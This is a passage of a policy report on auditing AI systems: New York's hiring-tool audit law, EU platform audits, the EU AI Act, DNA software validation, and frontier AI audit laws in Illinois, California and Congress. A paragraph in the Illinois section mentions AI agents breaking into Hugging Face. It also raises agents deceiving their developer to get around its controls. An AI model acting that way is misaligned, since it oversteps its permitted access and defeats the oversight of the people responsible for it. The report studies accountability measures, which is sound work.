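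People share blind spots too. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if their errors had been unrelated, probably because some inputs were harder to handle. Auditors who learned the trade from the same checklist, or at the same few AI companies, may likewise miss the same problems, even if they share no software.

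### Who should choose and pay?

Frontier AI evaluators get most of their money from philanthropy and the companies they assess. In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues consider alternatives in which insurers or business customers in high-risk sectors pay, or the money comes from a pool run by a regulator or a levy on the whole industry. They recommend none of these yet because they found little evidence beyond a few studies, and they call for progress on the question by the end of 2026. The table also lists rules about who may do the work.

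| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Levy-funded pool | The auditee no longer pays its own auditor | Whoever runs the pool gains power over auditors |
| Random assignment | The auditee can't shop for a lenient auditor | The auditor may lack the right expertise |
| Payment by insurers | The payer loses money if the audit understates an insured risk | Insurers have little reason to care about uninsured harm |
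| Compulsory rotation | The auditor has less future business to protect | Each new auditor has to learn the company again |
| Cooling-off period | People can't move straight between auditor and auditee | Few people have the skills |
| Ban on consulting | The auditor has no other sales to protect | Auditing must pay for itself |

Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion of AI auditing. A charge of 0.1 per cent on a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, for example, would raise $10 million a year. Who administers the money matters more. If an industry body chooses the auditors, it may prefer ones its members like, and the conflict of interest would shift from individual developers to the industry body.

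Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate audits, since they pay for the accidents that auditors miss, but only when the losses are ones they have to cover. If hardly any rejected applicants sue, the career-gap penalty costs the vendor's insurer almost nothing, and an auditor working for that insurer has little reason to look for it.

Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation does little by itself. An audit firm there could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors still reported falsely on a large scale. An auditor who loses one client to rotation can find another, and a reputation for leniency helps her do so. Random assignment removes that advantage, but it needs more care for AI companies than for textile plants, because an expert on hiring discrimination may not be qualified to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A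 regulator could choose at random from a list of people qualified for the particular audit, and let the company object only if it can show a conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

The frontier AI industry is small, which makes several ordinary safeguards hard to apply. Professional rules elsewhere treat an auditor as dependent on a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An audit firm paid equally by five developers gets 20 per cent of its fees from each, and would need at least seven to stay below 15. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors with other lines of business. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in the companies they would assess, and shares in private companies are hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues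 would bar lead auditors from owning such shares directly, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, they would let those who recently left a developer do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

Disclosure is cheaper than any of these remedies, but it may not help much. The accounting scholar Martin summarises a 2002 article in which Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that investors who learn of an auditor's conflict of interest can't work out how far to discount the auditor's opinion, and that disclosing the conflict might make the auditor more biased. Readers of an AI audit would have the same trouble, because they could know that the vendor paid for the report and still not know whether the true impact ratio is 0.70 or 0.78.

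ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the main international standard for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies and procedures for handling AI. It leaves the basic conflict of interest in place, because it builds on an older standard that lets clients pay their certifiers while acknowledging that this may threaten impartiality. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that ISO/IEC 42006 covers impartiality but not shared technology or the reliability of evidence. Certifying a management system also has the limitation that TÜV cited in its defence. The certifier checks procedures and not the finished product, so the hospital's vendor could hold a certificate while its tool went on marking down carers.

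An auditor paid by someone else still depends on the company for access. A non-profit evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to test its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence may put evaluators under pressure to soften their findings. The Gujarati plants could not use access to pressure their auditors, because the law required them to submit an audit and the regulator could close a plant that refused.

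## What have legally required audits achieved?

New York City has required audits of hiring tools since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the European Union published their first compulsory audits in late 2024. Judging these laws requires knowing how many organisations complied, what the auditors found, what changed as a result and who enforced the rules. Neither law has done well so far, and the drafters of New York's law made it almost impossible to tell even how many organisations complied.

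### Who has to comply in New York?

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined, but need not look at age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it does not stop an employer from using a tool that selects women half as often as men, although other laws may.

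The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. A New York hospital that automatically rejected everyone who scored below 70 would be covered. If the hospital then asked recruiters to glance at each application and recorded that they gave experience more weight than the score, the law would no longer apply, even if it used the same tool and rejected the same people. Job seekers have no formal way to challenge the hospital's account of how its recruiters weighed the score.

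For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They and the researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell University graduates, so the study gives little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

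The 95 per cent of employers for which no audit was found did not necessarily break the law. Some may have had no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs was not covered. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell from a missing audit whether the employer was required to have one. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York in order to comply, which is one of the few changes in behaviour that anyone has traced to the law.

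### What New York's auditors found

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. Of the 25 reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by a new one in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year while the employer uses the tool.

The two studies don't contradict each other, although their figures look very different. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits. The first figure is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits, each of which contains many ratios. Wright and colleagues had 13 different reports, with about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, a report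 with 30 ratios would have about an even chance of containing at least one low ratio. Some low ratios probably come from small groups, in which chance plays a large part.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference these people could make. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

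s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose a tool selects 20 per cent of men and 18 of 100 women, which gives a respectable ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women whom the tool rejected, the rate for women would be 18/150, or 12 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.60. If they were all women whom it selected, the ratio would be about 2.3. If the missing data were this extreme, 70 per cent of the ratios the researchers could check might be below 0.8, though they accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28 per cent, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a document that employers present as proof of fairness.

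Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and at least one auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain results from the same analyses, and a reader could not tell how many of the applicants had applied to any one company. For tools that produce scores, the auditor reports how many people in each group scored above the median. If the median were 55, men and women could be equally likely to score above it while far fewer women reached an employer's cut-off of 70.

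For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues held interviews between July 2023 and January 2024 with 17 people who worked with the law, mostly auditors. Most liked its aims but did not think it worked well. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor usually holds the data, and several auditors struggled to get it. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick the records that gave excellent results. Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half of them were women. Some employers had treated another of their own departments as the independent auditor.

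Some employers also paid for an audit and then did not publish it, according to auditors whom Wright and colleagues cite. This may be rational, because the fine for failing to publish is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuous violation, and a published ratio of 0.70 would be useful evidence for a plaintiff like Derek Mobley. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though they could not find out why. If employers mostly publish good results, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

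The city could have discouraged this, but it mostly waited for complaints. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city's helpline also misdirected 75 per cent of the staff's test calls, so a complaint might never have reached the department. Gerchick and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action.

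The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to train its staff, handle complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees. The study could be valuable if it includes employers that never published anything.

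### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's first problem, because the European Commission decides which platforms are large enough to need an audit and publishes the list. Article 37 requires each of these platforms to hire an independent auditor for a yearly audit. The auditor may not have sold the platform related services in the previous year, may not stay for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules prevent some conflicts of interest but leave the main one, since the platform still chooses and pays its auditor.

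The auditor checks the platform against a long list of legal duties and gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each. One negative conclusion generally makes the overall opinion negative. With any overall opinion other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to the text of the law on Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The platform can reject a recommendation but must explain why.

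KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in the audits' reputation. The table converts KPMG's percentages for the overall opinions into numbers of reports.

| | Published in 2024 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
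| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |

Almost every platform had to publish its audit report, though Temu and XNXX had still not done so by December 2025. The auditors also found real failures, which many New York audits did not. The most common failure in 2025 concerned the basic duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to appeal. 43 per cent of the reports gave a negative conclusion on this duty.

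The fall in negative conclusions from 11 to 6 per cent is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. The three percentages for each year add up to 100, so they exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. A platform's record would therefore improve if a new auditor reached no conclusion on duties that the previous auditor had found it failed to meet. Four platforms were also new to the second round, so the two figures cover different groups of platforms.

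*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) examines how auditors handled Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which require platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, such as threats to elections or to children. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits. All three belong to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, not to reach a conclusion on a duty that the European Commission is already investigating. Following that advice, auditors declined to judge how AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had handled these risks. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the advice and was the only one to give negative conclusions. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and use of data affected these risks. At one point X claimed to have written a separate assessment but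 could not produce it.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing in part that the Commission might reach a different view. For the second round it hired BDO, a member of the industry group, and BDO reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Only one other of the original 19 platforms changed its auditor. Albert notes that the law does not require platforms to keep the same auditor, and that other EU rules require companies to rotate theirs. But rotation is meant to bring in a tougher auditor, and a platform that chooses the replacement can pick a more lenient one.

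Auditors hold back because they fear legal trouble if the Commission, which can demand documents they have never seen, reaches a decision that contradicts theirs. As a result, the public learns less about the platforms that most worry the regulator than about others. An auditor could instead report what she tested and found, and state that she had not seen the Commission's evidence.

Auditors also disagreed about how open investigations should affect the overall opinion. In 2025 BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, although its conclusions on individual duties were all positive or positive with comments. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of them in 2025, apparently with the same auditor. Part of that change may be due to KPMG's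 counting method, since Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the law and KPMG counted each judgement once for every duty in the article.

In the first round, auditors used ISAE 3000, a standard from the accounting profession, under which they inspect documents, interview managers, watch procedures and sometimes repeat them. The EU's own rules require little more of the evidence than that it be relevant, sufficient and reliable. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that auditors tested the same duties inconsistently and often without much technical depth. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of reports on 19 services, found serious difficulties in how auditors verified platforms' transparency. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) reports that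 auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law, and that platforms had defined some of the benchmarks for their own compliance.

A platform's procedures can look sound in its documents while its system does something else. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok's explanations of why it recommends a video. For accounts that had never commented on anything, 34 per cent of the videos came with the explanation "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only that TikTok gives explanations would not have found that these were false. Solarova and colleagues suggest that auditors run automated accounts that behave like ordinary users. For example, auditors could check the ban on profile-based advertising to minors by creating accounts for imaginary teenagers and recording the advertisements they receive.

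It is hard to find a case where an audit led to enforcement. According to KPMG, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations by early 2026. Three of the investigations had ended by then, two in binding commitments and one in a €120 million fine for X. The Commission had opened the X case in December 2023, before any audit existed, and it based its decision on its own findings. Its staff may well read the audits and ask better questions as a result, but nothing in the public record shows how much they use them. The Commission's requests for information focused on Articles 34 and 35, the articles on which auditors had told it the least.

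### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, unlike New York's law and the Digital Services Act, requires a check on whether a hiring tool used by a hospital in Europe works properly. The Act treats hiring tools as high-risk, so a vendor must complete a conformity assessment before selling one. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

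For most high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and welfare benefits, the vendor does this check itself. It reviews its own procedures and technical documents and signs a declaration that the system complies. Some biometric systems, such as face recognition, need a check involving an outside "notified body" if the developer has not fully followed officially recognised standards. AI in products that already need outside certification goes through that process, so a tumour detector would usually need a notified body under the EU's rules on medical devices. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the Act's duties for high-risk systems as "predominantly self-regulatory".

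These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and most other stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. There are no results to judge yet. On paper, the Act covers much more than New York's law, because an impact ratio doesn't show where the training data came from or whether recruiters can overrule the tool. But New York employers must use an outside auditor, while in Europe the vendor that missed the career-gap penalty in testing would also decide whether its testing was good enough. Authorities can demand the vendor's documents afterwards, and the value of the self-assessment will depend largely on how often they do.

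### Audits that met the standard

A study of DNA software gives some reason to doubt that better technical standards will produce better audits, which is the hope behind much of this legislation. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software when a sample from a crime scene contains DNA from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the sample as it is if the suspect did not. American laboratories must test such software themselves before using it in criminal cases. In 2020 a forensic standards board published ASB 018, a standard for these tests.

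In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared five laboratory reports on a program called STRmix, more than 280 pages in all, with the standard. They listed every requirement that the standard states with the word "shall" and, wherever the wording was unclear, chose the reading most favourable to the laboratory. Read this way, all five reports could count as compliant. The researchers then examined whether the reports achieved the purposes that the standard and its factsheet give for such tests.

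The main purpose is to establish which kinds of sample the software can handle. None of the five reports contains limits on those samples based on the errors found. American judges have excluded results from samples that went beyond a laboratory's limits, but the defence cannot argue for exclusion on that ground if the laboratory never set any. The prosecution can still point to the standard, and one federal court has counted compliance with it in favour of admitting the software's results.

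The tests also left out much of what happens in a real case. An analyst has to tell STRmix how many people contributed to a sample. In one of the New York City laboratory's tests, analysts underestimated this number for 25 of 40 samples containing DNA from five people, and some of the software's misses came from these samples. When two other laboratories tested the software's accuracy, they gave it the true number, which no analyst would know in a real case. One of them, the Maryland State Police, tested how much results vary between runs on a single sample from four people. It reported that STRmix wrongly excluded true contributors in up to 16 per cent of tests and wrongly included other people in up to 1.3 per cent. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", though it had not said beforehand what results it expected.

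Jin and colleagues blame the wording of the standard. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong guess about the number of contributors, but it does not specify what they must measure or what result would count as a failure. Three of the reports were older than the standard and still met it, which suggests that it required little beyond what laboratories were already doing.

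The study covers five reports, the only ones in the public repository the researchers searched, though STRmix's developers say that 91 American laboratories use the software. Only the Maryland report claims to follow ASB 018. An official assessor might read that standard more strictly than the researchers did. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases that involve such software. But anyone can check that the reports state no limits, and that finding doesn't depend on how one reads the standard.

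### What the reports may be missing

Defenders of these laws can reply that it is too early to judge them. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared Local Law 144 to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better. Financial auditing also developed slowly. Large American companies have had to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, but the board that inspects their auditors came some seventy years later. Some of the auditors in New York said the law had led to conversations their clients had never had, and that employees had become more willing to question how their company used AI.

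The best effects of an audit may never appear in its report. If the vendor of a hiring tool knows that an auditor is coming, it may test the tool privately, find that it penalizes career gaps, and remove the penalty. The auditor then reports an impact ratio of 0.95, which is close to parity, and the audit appears to have achieved nothing. There are signs that this happens. Some auditors of online platforms had a separate category for problems that the company had fixed during the audit period, though KPMG's figures combine that category with other comments.

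A law that works well and a law that employers evade can produce the same reports, because impact ratios would be high whether vendors had fixed their tools or employers had hidden their bad results. The second explanation currently has more support in New York, since auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios below four-fifths. However, this evidence consists of a few auditors' impressions, not measurements.

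Better records could settle the matter if the city required employers to register each audit when they commission it and to file both the first and final results, in confidence if necessary. If the ratio rose from 0.72 in the first results to 0.86 in the final ones after the vendor changed the tool, the audit probably helped. If employers never published half the registered audits, the published ones would be a biased sample. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that a public agency keep all the published audits in one place and preserve the old ones, because some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

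It would also help to know what would have happened without the law. A researcher could compare impact ratios for jobs in New York with those for similar jobs in Chicago, before and after July 2023. But a vendor that fixed its tool for New York would probably sell the same version in Chicago, so the comparison could miss an improvement. It might be better to compare vendors that had many customers in New York with vendors that had few.

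The most convincing test would copy the experiment in Gujarat. The city could choose employers at random, tell half of them that inspectors would repeat their audits from the original records, and see whether more of that half published results and whether their figures were more accurate. The Commission could do the same with platforms, using simulated accounts. Forensic laboratories could receive test samples disguised as real cases. New York has already promised to start interviewing employers and looking at their tools, so choosing some of them by lottery would add little cost.

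## How are the developers of the most capable models being checked?

New York employers have needed outside audits of their hiring tools since 2023, but no American law yet in force requires an outside audit of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Illinois will require one from January 2028, and two proposals in Congress would go further. For now, American outsiders can inspect these companies mostly because the companies allow it, under arrangements that are only weeks old.

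### Illinois: auditing a company's own promises

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. The law requires audits only of a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company with an equally powerful model and revenue of $400 million would have to report serious incidents but would not need an auditor.

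The law covers catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. An audit for these risks would not reveal why a hiring tool gives carers lower scores.

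From 2028 each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including which capabilities the company would treat as dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must then follow its framework. Every year it must hire an auditor to check whether it has complied with these duties and some related ones, such as publishing a report with each new model.

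The law does not set a limit on risk or a minimum amount of testing. Suppose a company's framework promises eight weeks of testing before each release, but the company stops after five because it hears that a rival is about to launch. The company has broken the law, and the auditor should report this. But five weeks would have been enough if the company had first cut the promise to four weeks and published the new framework with a justification within 30 days. A company that had promised only "appropriate" testing would be even harder to catch. The forensic laboratories that tested DNA software met their equally vague standard in much the same way.

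Letting companies write their own frameworks has some advantages. A testing rule that legislators wrote in 2026 might be useless by 2028, and a company that weakens its framework has to do so in public. An audit could also expose a company that broke a sensible promise. But a clean audit report will mean only that the company kept its promises, and readers will have to judge whether those promises were any good.

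### What the auditor sees and what the state gets

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the auditor can still lose next year's work over an unfavourable one, which was the problem in Gujarat. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of such models, but does not license them.

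The company must give the auditor access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the law. It can make her read them on its premises, restrict her notes and forbid copies. The law does not mention access to staff or models, so a company might argue that it need not arrange interviews or let her run tests. Her report has to describe the information she reviewed, so readers should at least be able to tell if she relied entirely on documents.

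The report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have enough authority. The auditor must describe her methods and disclose any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

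The company must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can first remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify these redactions as far as it safely can. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report, the law again entitles them only to a redacted version, and it makes no one responsible for checking whether the redactions were necessary.

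The attorney general might get the full report through a lawsuit. The Illinois General Assembly seems to have expected the state to hold unredacted copies sometimes, because it exempted them from freedom of information requests. The law also protects employees who work on safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a specific, substantial danger. These employees may be the state's best chance of learning that a redaction hides something serious.

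Only the attorney general can sue for penalties when a company skips its audit, makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The larger amount is less than three hours of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year.

In Bovens's terms, the law handles the first half of the accountability relationship well. It names the company as the actor, so the company cannot shift responsibility to its suppliers or customers, and it makes the company explain its conduct to someone who understands the subject. The law is weaker on judgement and consequences. The auditor can see everything relevant but can't impose penalties or other consequences, while the attorney general can go to court but may have read only a version the company redacted. Neither can stop a release under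 this law. People harmed by a model get no new right to sue, although they keep any claims they already had.

The Illinois law would probably not have required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI might still have had to report the break-in if the agents had deceived it to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The yearly audit might be a better check, because the developer's framework must cover risks from internal use. An auditor could examine whether OpenAI had followed its own rules for testing agents, though possibly months later.

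### California: rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that regulate people who audit AI. Neither requires developers to be audited. An earlier state law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the final text of the law that creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. This means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that state law requires for an AI system. The definition does not depend on a model's size, so it could include some audits of hiring tools.

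A registered auditor may not audit her own work, or take on a company if a financial or business relationship would be likely to impair her independence. Ordinary audit fees don't count as such a relationship. An audit firm cannot use someone who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only until the audit ends.

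The audit report goes to the company, and this law does not require the company to publish it or send it to the state. The report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access, and the auditor must keep her supporting documents for ten years. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state's Government Operations Agency, which can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the requirements by following their profession's rules.

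The second law, SB 813, requires the same agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an IVO can accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the fees do not depend on the result. It must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence, but it does not have to tell them what it found at any company. The Office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

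An earlier draft of the law, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have had a new state commission write two sets of standards for AI systems, one for legal compliance and a higher one for safety beyond the legal minimum. The final law has no commission. It requires the agency to set criteria for choosing auditors, and the auditors propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply. California may therefore end up with well-qualified auditors who disagree about what a safe model is.

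These laws could still matter, because a later law that requires audits could use the register and criteria from the start. MLex quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". Virginia's new law only requires state officials to study whether a system of IVOs would be feasible and what effects it would have, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

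### Two proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, on 4 June 2026. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill based on part of the draft, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. The bill's number is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The table compares both proposals with the Illinois law.

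| | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves auditors? | Nobody | CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models | The Commerce Department, for assessments of the largest developers |
| What do they judge? | Whether the company kept to its framework and the law | Legal compliance, and whether the framework is adequate | Compliance with the framework and, for the largest developers, whether it is adequate |
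| How often? | Yearly | Twice a year | Yearly, plus at least twice a year for the largest developers |
| What if they find imminent danger? | No special procedure | They must refer it to prosecutors | They must tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can stop the model |
| What happens to state laws? | Not applicable | It overrides state rules on developing models, for three years | It overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date |

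The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit, much like the one in Illinois, for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO to assess whether their framework and safeguards are good enough. A developer could fail this assessment even if it kept every promise, so the requirement addresses the main weakness of the Illinois law.

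The IVO would have the right to access staff and systems as well as documents. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not persuade it to soften the findings before the government read them. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to state whether that was enough. If new information later led the IVO to conclude that a favourable report was no longer correct, it would have to report this within seven days.

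An IVO would judge safeguards "acceptable" if the model's expected benefits outweighed the expected losses from catastrophe. Suppose a model is expected to bring $5 billion of benefits a year but could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion a year and the model passes. If it is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. No auditor can yet reliably tell which chance is right, because the disaster has never happened. The developer is also likely to know more about the benefits than the IVO and has a strong incentive to overestimate them.

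The bill would not directly fine a developer for ignoring an IVO's recommendations, although the Commerce Department could write rules on when corrective action is required. An IVO that found safeguards so poor that they created an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use in such an emergency, even if no IVO had reported it.

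A provisional order could last up to about 45 days, and a final one 90 days at a time. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could ask the Secretary for a quick hearing, but it normally could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final one was issued. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

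The bill would take some powers from state officials and give them others. It would probably override the Illinois audit, but perhaps not California's register, because the register puts obligations on auditors and the bill protects developers. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers under the federal law. They could also ask the Commerce Department to review redactions in an IVO's report, which would make it easier to challenge secrecy than it is in Illinois. The department and the US attorney general could read the full report.

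The sponsors argue that one national standard is better than a patchwork of state laws, which is a reasonable point about companies that sell the same model in every state. But a federal law that overrides the states also prevents them from trying something stricter, and the FRONTIER Act could do so permanently. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

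Neither proposal is law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. The federal government can still pressure states without a new law. In Utah, a bill on frontier AI died in the state senate this year after the Trump administration sent a letter about it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

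### Should verification protect anyone from lawsuits?

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a March 2025 version of the bill that would have given a developer civil immunity for harm caused by a model if an approved private body had certified it. A later draft would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. The version that Newsom signed instead makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim. If a certified model injures someone, the developer can present its audit in court, and the victim can argue that the audit was superficial.

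A serious argument for the original version was that immunity would give a company a strong reason to find an auditor and meet the auditor's standards. Without a legal benefit, a company may not pay for a voluntary audit, especially if a bad result could help someone sue it.

But immunity also makes a lenient auditor more valuable. Suppose a developer expects $50 million in claims over a model. Under the first version of SB 813, a certificate would have been worth up to $50 million to that developer, whether or not the model was safe. Victims would have lost their claims when they most needed to question the certificate. The final wording seems about right, since it gives a careful developer some credit for its audit and lets the court find out how good the audit was.

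The FRONTIER Act would protect auditors, but not developers, from lawsuits. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths and serious injuries caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, and victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

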